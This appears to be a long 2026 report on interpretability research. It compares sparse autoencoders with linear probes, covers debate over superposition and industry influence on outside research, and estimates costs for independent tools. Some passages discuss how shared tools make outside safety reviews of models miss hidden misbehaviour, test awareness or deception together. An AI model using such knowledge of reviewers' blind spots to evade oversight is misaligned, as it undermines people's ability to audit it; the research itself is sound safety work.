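How much a change of direction harms an unfinished paper depends on the paper's goal. Suppose a doctoral student began designing an SAE with lower reconstruction error in January 2025. Two months later, Google DeepMind, which had released the most comprehensive open SAEs, advised researchers to put much less effort into that goal. The student could still publish, but would probably need to show that the new design helped with a practical task and compare it with a linear probe. Training the probe takes little compute, but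 the SAE might perform worse than the probe. A student who was using SAEs to look for unexpected concepts in Gemma would have lost much less, because Google DeepMind still recommends them for that.

Courses change more slowly than research teams. Nine months after the negative results, the ARENA course was preparing to move its exercises to Gemma Scope 2. Its students will therefore learn on tools that are well made but that their creators no longer expect to transform the field. This is a reason to teach probes and steering vectors alongside SAEs.

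If recent work on neurons holds up, much of this upkeep could become unnecessary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the neurons of open-weight models directly, without training a dictionary or collecting labelled examples. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron "poles" examined (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main function.

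### Did outsiders give up on sparse autoencoders?

Nobody appears to have counted papers on SAEs before and after Google DeepMind cut back its SAE research in March 2025, but outside work on them continued. Cho and colleagues, Delisle and Tan, and Kim and colleagues all published studies of the first Gemma Scope in 2026, two years after its release. Alibaba released Qwen-Scope 13 months after Google DeepMind's cutback, so developers do not all change direction together. Anthropic's fellows were still developing SAEs in June 2026, when Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) introduced a version that averages over turns of a conversation.

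The questions did become more critical. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examines whether SAEs do any better than random baselines, citing a growing number of negative results as motivation. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* argues that the field should judge research partly by what its explanations enable people to do, much as Google DeepMind had. It is hard to say how far Google DeepMind caused this change, because Kantamneni and colleagues ran their comparisons in parallel, and anyone who trained a good linear probe could have discovered the same weakness.

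Most of the field had probably not followed Google DeepMind by the end of 2025. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, put the number of people working on mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, in the hundreds. The figures use different definitions, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with Google DeepMind's impression that most researchers still preferred curiosity-driven basic science.

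### How companies influence research without controlling it

A developer can also affect outside research without intending to. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe several ways companies shape what independent scientists find, most of which don't involve fraud. Their evidence comes mainly from social media companies and older industries such as tobacco, and they do not discuss interpretability tools. Some of the mechanisms they describe apply much better than others to free tools.

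Withdrawal of access is the risk that applies least to openly released interpretability tools. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which many researchers had used to study its platforms, and X told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. Google can't similarly cut off someone who has already downloaded Gemma Scope 2 and follows its open licence. Qwen-Scope's terms are less secure, since a user who breaks them loses authorisation. Research on closed models is more like research on Meta's platforms. When Meta let selected academics study its effects on the 2020 US election, it had to approve every experimental design, and the project's independent observer called this "independence by permission".

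Funding is more relevant, because a company can support researchers whose methods already suit it without telling them what to find. Those researchers then publish more and rise to senior positions, and their approach spreads. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection. Anthropic pays fellows who work on methods its staff invented, and it helps to fund the website where most outsiders encounter those methods. There is no evidence that this has distorted any particular result. The fellows also label their work as part of Anthropic's programme, whereas many academics funded by technology companies do not disclose that funding. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people it has supported, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 independent academic publications that acknowledge Meta's funding.

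Design choices probably matter most. Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical threshold in a study of the platform's benefits, while joint studies with academics on its possible harms to democracy used a stricter one. New studies often copy such choices from older ones, and do so by default when they use a free tool, so a bias can spread even to researchers who have no connection with the company.

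An honest mistake can spread in the same way, as one did with SAEs. Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 improving the balance between reconstruction error and sparsity, and outside researchers judged most of their own new SAE designs by the same measures. Google DeepMind now says this was a significant mistake, because nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

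Companies have also funded research that draws attention away from their products, as Coca-Cola did with studies linking obesity to lack of exercise. Nobody has shown that an AI developer released interpretability tools for this purpose. But a free tool makes some questions much easier to study than others, whatever the developer intended. With Gemma Scope 2, a student can study the features of Gemma 3 in an afternoon but cannot study those of Gemini.

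Google DeepMind's negative results are evidence against another of the paper's concerns, that companies publish only what flatters them. The team reported that a method it had spent a year on did not work well, then explained its own mistakes. But the finding that SAEs perform worse than linear probes does not threaten Google's sales. Publishing evidence that a product was unsafe would be a harder test of the company's openness. Anthropic has come closer to such a test by publishing investigations of cyber incidents that involved its models, although outsiders cannot know what it left out.

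In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) describe a broader shift of data, computing power and engineering talent from universities to private laboratories, whose results universities find increasingly hard to reproduce or challenge. The careers of two researchers who tested SAEs fit this pattern. Subhash Kantamneni went on to co-lead Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders, and Josh Engels became a co-author of Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme. Chesterman and Loy advise universities to evaluate research, track where results come from and make sure others can reproduce them, rather than compete at the technological frontier. Maintaining tools that developers have lost interest in would suit that role, but it would need funding.

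### Should universities follow the developers?

Google DeepMind believes that its pragmatic approach suits outsiders too. The approach has a particular advantage for them because it starts with methods that need few resources, so a group that adopts it depends less on developers' releases.

The problems the programme favours are harder for outsiders to study. The work on Sonnet 4.5 required its activations, and Google DeepMind's own search for strange behaviour used transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro. The team partly attributes the success of Lindsey's group to early access to new models and private data. It also holds projects on very small models, such as GPT-2 Small, to a higher standard, because these models' quirks may not carry over to advanced systems. But many universities can afford only small models. Academics who copy the developers' priorities may therefore be competing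 with people who have better access to the necessary models and data.

Some critics object to the programme itself. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability research has to beat simpler methods that don't carry its extra overhead, so work survives if it wins that comparison, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

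Google DeepMind concedes that the argument for curiosity-driven research might be right and wants some of the field to work that way, but says such work is already too common and that researchers easily lose months to it. The team recommends checking after about two weeks whether an idea is leading anywhere, and continuing only as a deliberate choice. It also says that practical tasks are compatible with seeking understanding. For example, a researcher who thinks they know why a model deceives users can predict which small change to the prompt will stop the deception, then test the prediction.

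Universities are better placed than companies to pursue questions with no early benefit. A doctorate lasts several years, much longer than the 6 to 18 months that Anthropic's team now has in mind, and fewer people at developers will be working on the same questions. Long projects can still fail, and a student whose project fails has more to lose than a company that can move its staff to other work.

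Cammarata, at the startup Goodfire, recently spent many months re-examining neurons that the field had given up on, including those in a circuit that he and Chris Olah had found in 2019 and used as evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts together. Researchers had once found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image-recognition model. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

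## Does a shared tool make outside reviews fail together?

Suppose five outside teams examine the same open-weight model for hidden misbehaviour and all find nothing. Their reviews count as five checks only if their errors are independent. If every team searched with the same sparse autoencoder (SAE), they could all have missed the same fault for the same reason.

### How much independence is worth

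Take a model that does have a fault. Let b be the probability that the tool cannot reveal it, and e the probability that a reviewer overlooks it even though the tool could reveal it. If n reviewers share one tool, the probability that they all miss the fault is

b + (1 − b)eⁿ

If each reviewer has a separate tool and the tools' blind spots are independent, it is

(b + (1 − b)e)ⁿ

The table uses illustrative values of b = 0.2 and e = 0.3, because nobody seems to have measured either one for a real safety review.

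| Reviewers | All miss the fault, one shared tool | All miss the fault, separate tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 27.2% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 20.2% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 0.03% |

Reviewers who share a tool can catch one another's mistakes but not errors in the tool, so extra reviewers soon add little. A sixth reviewer with the same tool would lower the 20.2% chance that every reviewer misses the problem by just over 0.1 percentage points. If one of the five switched to an independent tool instead, the chance would fall to 9.1%.

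Real tools fall between the two columns, because different tools can rest on the same theory. Suppose tools built on a certain theory all cannot detect the same 5% of faults, and each also has independent gaps that bring its total to 20%. Five reviewers using five such tools would all miss a fault about 6% of the time, nearly four times as often as with fully independent tools.

### The assumption behind sparse autoencoders

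Superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, is the obvious candidate for such a theory. It is the usual reason for training an SAE. Researchers at AI companies did much of the work on it. *Toy Models of Superposition*, from researchers at Anthropic and Harvard, appeared in the Transformer Circuits Thread in September 2022. A year later, another Anthropic paper there argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes how this work led to SAEs.

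Outside researchers have largely adopted the premise along with the tools. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which uses Gemma Scope 2, gives superposition as the hypothesised reason that neurons are hard to read. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes moving beyond individual neurons as the "current consensus". A reviewer who switches from Gemma Scope to Alibaba's Qwen-Scope gets a different developer's choices but the same premise. Transcoders and the attribution graphs that researchers build from them also depend on it, but probes and behavioural tests don't.

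A neuron can respond to unrelated concepts without superposition. Suppose a model has two neurons and two concepts. One concept activates both neurons equally, and the other raises the first neuron's activation and lowers the second's by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the concepts' directions are at right angles. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways neurons can look mixed for reasons other than superposition. According to *Sparse Transformer* (2026), earlier tests of whether superposition causes mixed neurons used toy models whose features the experimenters had defined.

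### What Cammarata thinks the field misread

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI before joining Goodfire, challenged the main evidence for superposition. He had helped produce that evidence as a co-author of *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper on the image-recognition model InceptionV1.

The best-known example is a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says it detects a V shape common to both. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese account of the essay, adds that fox faces and V-shaped jets of water also activate this neuron, while round objects have the opposite effect.

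The other example is a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The *Zoom In* team thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron retrieves it, that he never saw another circuit of this kind, and that he knows of no other published example. In Leiphone's account, the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which can be cars or dogs.

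The mistake seems to have come from a shared tool. Researchers used to study a neuron by having a program synthesise the image that activated it most. InceptionV1's training pictures included many more dogs than cars, so the synthesised images tended to show fur and whiskers even when the neuron was responding to a shape. Everyone who used the technique would have seen the same misleading animal features.

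Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually extends to things related to what it already detects. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end of this process might think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

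According to Leiphone, he also tested what happens when a network has too few neurons by cutting one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining it. Superposition would predict that each of the ten neurons would mix unrelated concepts. Instead, all ten were readable, and each covered a broader category, such as curves and rings in general rather than curves at one angle.

This test is less decisive than it looks because the layer dealt mostly with curves. The theory predicts that concepts will share space when each one is rare, because rare concepts seldom interfere with each other. Curves appear in almost every photograph, so a network would gain little by packing them together. The same test would be more convincing on a layer that represents thousands of rare objects or facts.

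For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is the preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, in which roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in Anthropic's small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret about 1.7% of neurons. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, but warns that the percentages depend on how researchers define "one thing".

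### Replies to the essay and later tests

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford considered the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that the field understands less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

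Older evidence from the same image model also counts against Cammarata. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the model's early layers and found curve detectors that researchers had not seen by examining single neurons. These detectors filled gaps in the known set, and the SAEs also split some mixed neurons into simpler features. Cammarata reportedly found the opposite, that SAE features respond to a range several times broader than the original neurons do.

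On 10 November, Cammarata and four colleagues published a more technical study of a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They had AI agents describe each neuron's function. A second model used these descriptions to judge whether a neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. Random text is an easy comparison, since it rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. The descriptions also let a model write text that activated the neurons more than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is a stronger result. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

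inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the sparsity result on 23 open models. The team kept the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model needed per token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons were readable, nobody could read 286,000 of them for each token. A Gemma Scope 2 SAE lists at most about 150 features per layer, which would remain useful to a reviewer whether or not superposition is true.

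Reading neurons can also mislead reviewers. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron never mentions "John". The neuron looks fairly simple when judged by what it contributes, even though the texts that activate it look like a mixture. Reviewers who switched from SAEs to neurons but kept the old labelling method would carry over one source of error.

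Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that both sides could be partly right. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream that runs between layers, because the pressure to compress information is greater there, but not in the MLP neurons, where overlapping concepts would cause too much interference. If so, Cammarata's findings about neurons would have little bearing on Qwen-Scope, whose SAEs all work on the residual stream.

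SAEs could also remain useful if their original justification fails. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that methods of this kind can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The dispute therefore casts more doubt on the reason for using SAEs than on any particular result obtained with them.

If Cammarata is right about InceptionV1, many separate teams accepted a misreading for about six years. They could have checked, since the model was public, but the theory made studying single neurons look like a waste of time. Goodfire has its own interest in the outcome. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring or working with Goodfire. Independent groups can test the claims on open models,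 as inneratom-ai did, but *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the claims hold for closed ones.

### Outsiders who tested Gemma Scope against simpler methods

The best evidence against the worry comes from researchers who used a developer's tool to show that it was weaker than people had hoped, as two studies from early 2025 did with Gemma Scope.

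*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Stanford, compared SAEs with other ways of detecting concepts and steering models, using Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Potts co-wrote the paper, so one of the essay's sceptics had already been critical of SAEs.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AxBench team tested methods for detecting concepts. For each of 500 concepts, the team generated texts with and without the concept, then measured how well each method could tell them apart. Four simpler methods did better than the sparse autoencoder (SAE). They included logistic regression on the model's activations, which is a kind of linear probe, and asking a language model whether the concept was present.

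In the steering test in *AxBench*, the model had to work a concept into its answer to an ordinary request, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge when a user asked where to go that day. The SAE method amplified the feature that best predicted the concept. A language model then judged whether the answer was fluent, was relevant and included the concept. Prompting did better than every other method, and finetuning also beat the SAE. Prompting has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions, but a practical user would still choose it.

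Kantamneni and colleagues focused on detection, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task they trained one classifier on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of the text and another on an SAE's features for the same model. They repeated the comparison with few examples, with one answer much more common than the other, and with some labels wrong. The SAE classifier did not outperform the activation classifier in any of these settings.

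Peng and colleagues explain this by noting that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain information that was missing from the activation, and usually loses some. SAEs could still have helped when training data was scarce, because a small set of meaningful features might stop a classifier from learning accidental patterns. The settings with few examples and wrong labels therefore gave SAEs their best chance, but they still did not outperform the alternatives.

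SAE probes appeared to have an advantage when they combined information from all the tokens in a text rather than just the last one. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that this advantage shrank once Kantamneni's team gave ordinary probes a similar ability. A study using the same public SAEs without this stronger comparison could have reported a success.

The weakness does not seem limited to Google's suite. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark that tested how well methods could make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from ordinary activations scored 84.5, and the SAE version scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

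None of these researchers became loyal to Gemma Scope by using it. Arora and Wu later led the work that traced circuits through neurons directly, without a trained dictionary. Outside researchers, including Karne, also did many of the audits of labels and benchmarks, and Google DeepMind published similar negative results about its own SAEs.

### The case for the autoencoders

SAEs have done better in later work. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), of the Technical University of Denmark, returned to the AxBench test and selected and labelled features with a supervised method, which learns from examples with known answers. SAE steering then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of finetuning. They call this result a partial rebuttal.

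Part of the poor steering result therefore came from choosing the wrong features, not from a dictionary that lacked the right ones. Reviewers who all find features through the same public labels can thus share a weakness even when the SAE itself is sound. However, the improvement requires labelled examples of a concept, so the researcher gives up the SAE's main attraction, its ability to find concepts nobody specified in advance.

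Peng and colleagues argue that the real case for SAEs is that they can list candidate concepts when a researcher doesn't know what to look for. In both negative studies, the researchers had chosen a concept beforehand and used a tool to detect or produce it. An SAE can instead help find which qualities of a headline predict how many people click on it, or which concepts a model represents after it writes the first line of a poem.

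The distinction is persuasive, although Movva also led the study behind one of the two main positive examples. It also complicates safety reviews, which involve both kinds of task. A reviewer who wants to know whether a model recognises tests has already named the concept and should probably train a probe. A reviewer who wants to know whether anything at all is wrong has no specific concept in mind, and so has fewer other methods to check the SAE against.

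### Limited tools and biased tools

A tool can limit its users by leaving things out, or bias them by leading them towards a particular wrong answer. AxBench and the sparse-probing study are evidence of limits, as is Karne's finding that features often fail to activate on Serbian text.

Reviewers can allow for a limit they know about. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a certain fault, five reviewers find nothing, and reviewers never raise false alarms. With the illustrative numbers above, a reader who knows that all five used the same tool should lower the estimate to about 2.2%. A reader who thinks the reviews were independent would lower it to 0.2%. The tool has the same gap in both cases, but the second reader overcounts the evidence.

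There is less evidence of bias. The clearest measured case is the AuditBench experiment, in which giving an AI agent Petri transcripts made it focus more on Petri's themes and slightly lowered its overall success. Labels can have a similar effect, as when a feature called "deception" responds to stories about lying but not to a model's own lies. Natural language autoencoders sometimes invent details. All of these artifacts give users text that could mislead them, whereas an SAE without labels mostly just leaves things out. If the synthesised images misled researchers about InceptionV1 as Cammarata describes, they also did so by suggesting a wrong answer.

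Outside researchers detected the limits of Gemma Scope because they had answers to compare it with. Wu's and Kantamneni's teams knew which texts contained each concept, and they could also train a probe on the raw activations. Nobody has comparable answers for the hidden motives of a real model. Researchers can plant flaws in a model to test a tool, but this is only a partial substitute because the tool's success depends heavily on how they plant them.

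### Has a shared tool caused a wrong verdict?

There is no well-known case in which an outside safety review reached a wrong verdict because of a developer's interpretability tool. That is only mildly reassuring, because few outside verdicts have depended on such tools. Potts wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025) that he could not yet point to a safety success story for interpretability, and that most safety gains seemed to come from behavioural tests, changes to training and careful software design.

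Potts's example was the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing later training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no study of the model's internals gave a warning or helped with the fix. Potts added that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, while investing in interpretability for the long term.

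A wrong verdict would also be hard to recognise. Someone would have to discover the fault later, and the reviewers would have to have published enough detail to show that the failure came from the tool and not from their own judgement. False alarms are easier to catch than missed problems, because a false alarm comes with a flagged transcript that someone can check by hand, as researchers at the UK AI Security Institute did.

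## What can outside researchers build for themselves?

Reviewers who want their errors to be independent of a developer's need to get at least some of their tools elsewhere. Outsiders have built open models, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and software libraries that work without help from a frontier company. The smaller items cost little, but the larger ones depend on a few funders, including Nvidia, one of the most important.

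### Models with open training data

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, publishes the weights, code, training data and checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of its Olmo 3 model. The pretraining dataset, Dolma 3, contains about 1.26 billion documents. Another dataset, Dolci, contains the pairs of preferred and rejected answers that Ai2 used to shape the finished model's behaviour.

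Researchers studying how models learn have mostly used Pythia, which EleutherAI released in 2023 in several sizes with a shared training recipe. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time. These limits make it a poor subject for research on deception or on whether models know they are being tested.

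On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, its successor to Pythia, with five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, 1,707 checkpoints, and all the data and code. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on eight Nvidia B300 chips, or roughly 190 chip-hours. The largest takes about a week on 128 chips, or 21,500 chip-hours. A university group could therefore retrain the smallest model with one change to the data and see which features change, an experiment that nobody outside Google can do with Gemma.

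Olmicro has a drawback for interpretability, which is that four fifths of its layers are recurrent. These layers carry information forward in a running memory instead of accessing earlier tokens directly, so researchers will need to adapt circuit-tracing tools built for ordinary attention.

The Swiss project Apertus offers larger models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* says that the training data, which includes more than 1,000 languages, is fully documented and reproducible, as are the code and methods. That range would make Apertus useful for following up on Karne's finding that Gemma's features often fail to activate on Serbian text. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) released version 1.5 in July. Apertus has been downloaded more than four million times, but *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that weaknesses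 on key tasks still limit its competitiveness.

### What open data lets a reviewer check

A reviewer with open weights can show that a model behaves badly and perhaps find the features involved. If the reviewer also has the training data, they can look for the examples that caused the behaviour, remove them, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away.

Ai2 (2026) describes how Goodfire used Olmo 3 in this way. Preference training had improved the model's general abilities but also made it more willing to answer harmful requests, such as a request for dangerous instructions framed as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the change to Dolci examples in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. The same method showed that Olmo had also become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill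 the fish. Nobody had thought to test for this, and a reviewer with only the finished weights would have had to guess that it was worth checking.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer two tools that need different levels of access. SURF finds odd behaviors left over from training, such as rejecting a true fact because of the format of the question. It needs only the model's answers, so an outsider could run it on Claude. TURF traces those behaviors to particular training examples, so it needs the training data, which outsiders don't have for Claude.

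Pretraining data is harder to search because there is so much more of it. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that sampled 5.68 million Dolma 3 documents, less than half a percent of the total. Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty estimated how much each document had influenced Olmo 3's answers on four tests. Literature, customer support and question-and-answer threads were unusually influential for social reasoning. The researchers then made the model unlearn the most influential literary documents, and its social reasoning score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category.

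Researchers can also use checkpoints to resume a model's training with changed data. A team including Seo of KAIST AI did this with Olmo, starting from early, middle and late checkpoints (Ai2 describes the study). The team inserted new facts roughly every 100 steps and kept the rest of each batch the same, so it could trace any difference in what the model learned to the insertions.

Researchers who have a model's training data can still explain its behaviour incorrectly. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that removing flagged examples and retraining Olmo 2 7B significantly reduced its compliance with certain harmful requests. But *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested four families of methods, including variants of a Goodfire method, on broader behaviours of an Olmo model, and removing the examples they identified often worked less well than removing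 random ones. Both results could be right if a narrow behaviour comes from a few examples and a broad one from thousands that each contribute a little. Researchers can test that idea on Olmo because they can retrain it.

### Who pays for open models and computing time

The US National Science Foundation is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to an Ai2 project that will build open models for science. NSF says creating and studying powerful models now costs more than university laboratories can afford. Ai2's cluster for the project runs on Nvidia chips, so Nvidia supplies both the hardware and just over half the money.

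Ai2 has had a difficult year. GeekWire reported that at least ten former staff members had joined Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. Ai2's main backer, a foundation created under the late Paul Allen's instructions, now funds individual proposals instead of providing an overall annual budget. Olmicro shows that Ai2 can still produce useful models, but a researcher planning a five-year project around Olmo is taking a risk.

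Nvidia's support may also weaken. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, expects the company's generous funding of open models to end after the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The forecast is about open models in general, not the Ai2 grant, and Lambert acknowledges that Nvidia still has a financial interest in supporting them.

Apertus relies more on public money. EPFL's *Apertus* lists funding from the ETH Board, which oversees Switzerland's federal technical universities, and over 10 million GPU-hours on the Swiss supercomputer Alps for Apertus and related models.

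Groups without the backing of a national project can apply for time on public machines. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot distributes computing time contributed by government agencies and companies. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, more than 40 times as many as Ai2 used for its largest Olmicro model, though Ai2's were newer and faster. These machines have ample capacity for interpretability work, but interpretability researchers must compete for it with researchers in other fields.

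### Autoencoders and libraries

EleutherAI has published SAEs for its own Pythia models, and Fudan University's Llama Scope covers Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Training an SAE for a small model takes little compute. Li, at Columbia University, trained eight pairs of SAEs for two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, using about 200 million activations for each run. EleutherAI used 8.2 billion tokens for its public pair at the same layers, 41 times as many.

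Li's SAEs left about 11% and 16% of the variance unexplained at the two layers, compared with 12.5% and 14.8% for EleutherAI's public SAEs. The comparison is uneven because EleutherAI allowed only 16 active features per token, which makes reconstruction harder than with Li's 32. EleutherAI's dictionaries were also twice as wide. Still, a researcher who needs SAEs of roughly this quality for a small model doesn't need billions of tokens.

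Chanin trained sixteen SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, four on 1.5 billion tokens each and twelve on 300 million each. Together they used 9.6 billion tokens, which is within the 4 to 16 billion that Google DeepMind used for a single SAE in the first Gemma Scope.

The main software libraries also come from outside the frontier companies. SAELens, which Chanin maintains, trains and loads SAEs. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda started before joining Google DeepMind, gives researchers access to the activations of many open models. NNsight, from a group at Northeastern University, does the same and can also run experiments on large models hosted elsewhere. A new model design from Google or Alibaba can still require the maintainers to write new code.

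### The cost of an autoencoder for a 27-billion-parameter model

An SAE can train on the same activation more than once, which avoids generating and storing a new one each time. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, measured the limits of this reuse. In 96 runs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they varied the dictionary's width, the total number of activations used in training and the number of distinct activations.

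Quality improved quickly as the number of different activations grew, then levelled off. When training used 1.28 billion activations in total, counting repeats, an SAE with 16,000 features needed 20 to 40 million different activations and one with 128,000 features needed 160 to 320 million, so the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Reusing activations reduced the storage needed for the smaller SAE from 9.5 tebibytes to 153 gibibytes, which fits on a laptop.

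The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

EV = E∞ − A/D^α − B/N_eff^β

EV is the share of variance the SAE explains, and E∞ is the most it could explain with unlimited resources. The second term is the loss from having only D features. The third is the loss from limited data. In N_eff, each repeat of an activation counts for less than the one before. Wider dictionaries benefit from fewer repeats.

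These results allow a rough estimate for a larger model. Suppose a university group wants to train an SAE with 65,536 features on one layer of Gemma 3 27B, where each activation contains 5,376 numbers. The study suggests using 80 to 160 million different activations for an SAE of this width, and this estimate uses 160 million. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training an SAE takes about six operations per weight for each activation.

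| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Store the activations | 160 million × 5,376 × 2 bytes | 1.7 terabytes |
| Generate them | 160 million × 27 billion × 2 | 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations |
| Count the SAE's weights | 2 × 5,376 × 65,536 | 705 million |
| Train on 1.28 billion activations, with repeats | 1.28 billion × 705 million × 6 | 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations |
| Total computation | 8.6 × 10¹⁸ + 5.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations |

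An Nvidia H100 chip running at 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 30% of its peak, would finish the job in 13 hours. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, the job would cost about $40. Without reuse, it would take 69 hours and cost about $200.

The estimate goes well beyond the study's evidence. Koriagin and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, ran each configuration in the main experiment only once and did not measure running times. Failed runs and the search for good settings could easily multiply the cost by ten, but many research groups could afford even $400.

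By the same arithmetic, one SAE for each of the model's 62 layers would take about 320 hours. Storing all the activations at once would take 107 terabytes, so a group would probably work on a few layers at a time. A group could plausibly build this minimal set, but matching Gemma Scope 2, which has 20 networks per layer, would be much harder.

Reusing a small set of activations can leave out rare concepts that matter for safety research. If a concept appears in a fraction p of tokens, and the tokens are independent, the chance that it is missing from U activations is (1 − p)^U. For a concept that appears once in ten million tokens, a set of 20 million activations contains two examples on average, but has a 14% chance of containing none. A set of 160 million contains 16 on average. A reviewer interested in rare concepts should therefore use some of the resources saved by reuse to add text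 that contains them.

### Cheap checks on a borrowed tool

Most outsiders will go on downloading SAEs, which is reasonable if they check the findings that matter.

Researchers can check whether a finding holds across random seeds by training two SAEs with their own recipe and changing only the seed. Once the activations are stored, the second SAE requires only the training step, about five hours in the example above. If the finding also appears in the developer's SAE, it is less likely to depend on the developer's choices.

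Requiring each feature in one SAE to match a single feature in the other is too strict. In Li's experiments, only a fifth of the feature directions in one run corresponded to a single feature in another, and the rest needed a combination of several features or had no good match. Researchers should also check features just below the activation cutoff. When Li compared graphs across runs using only active features, adding the 10% of inactive features nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of what the comparison had lost.

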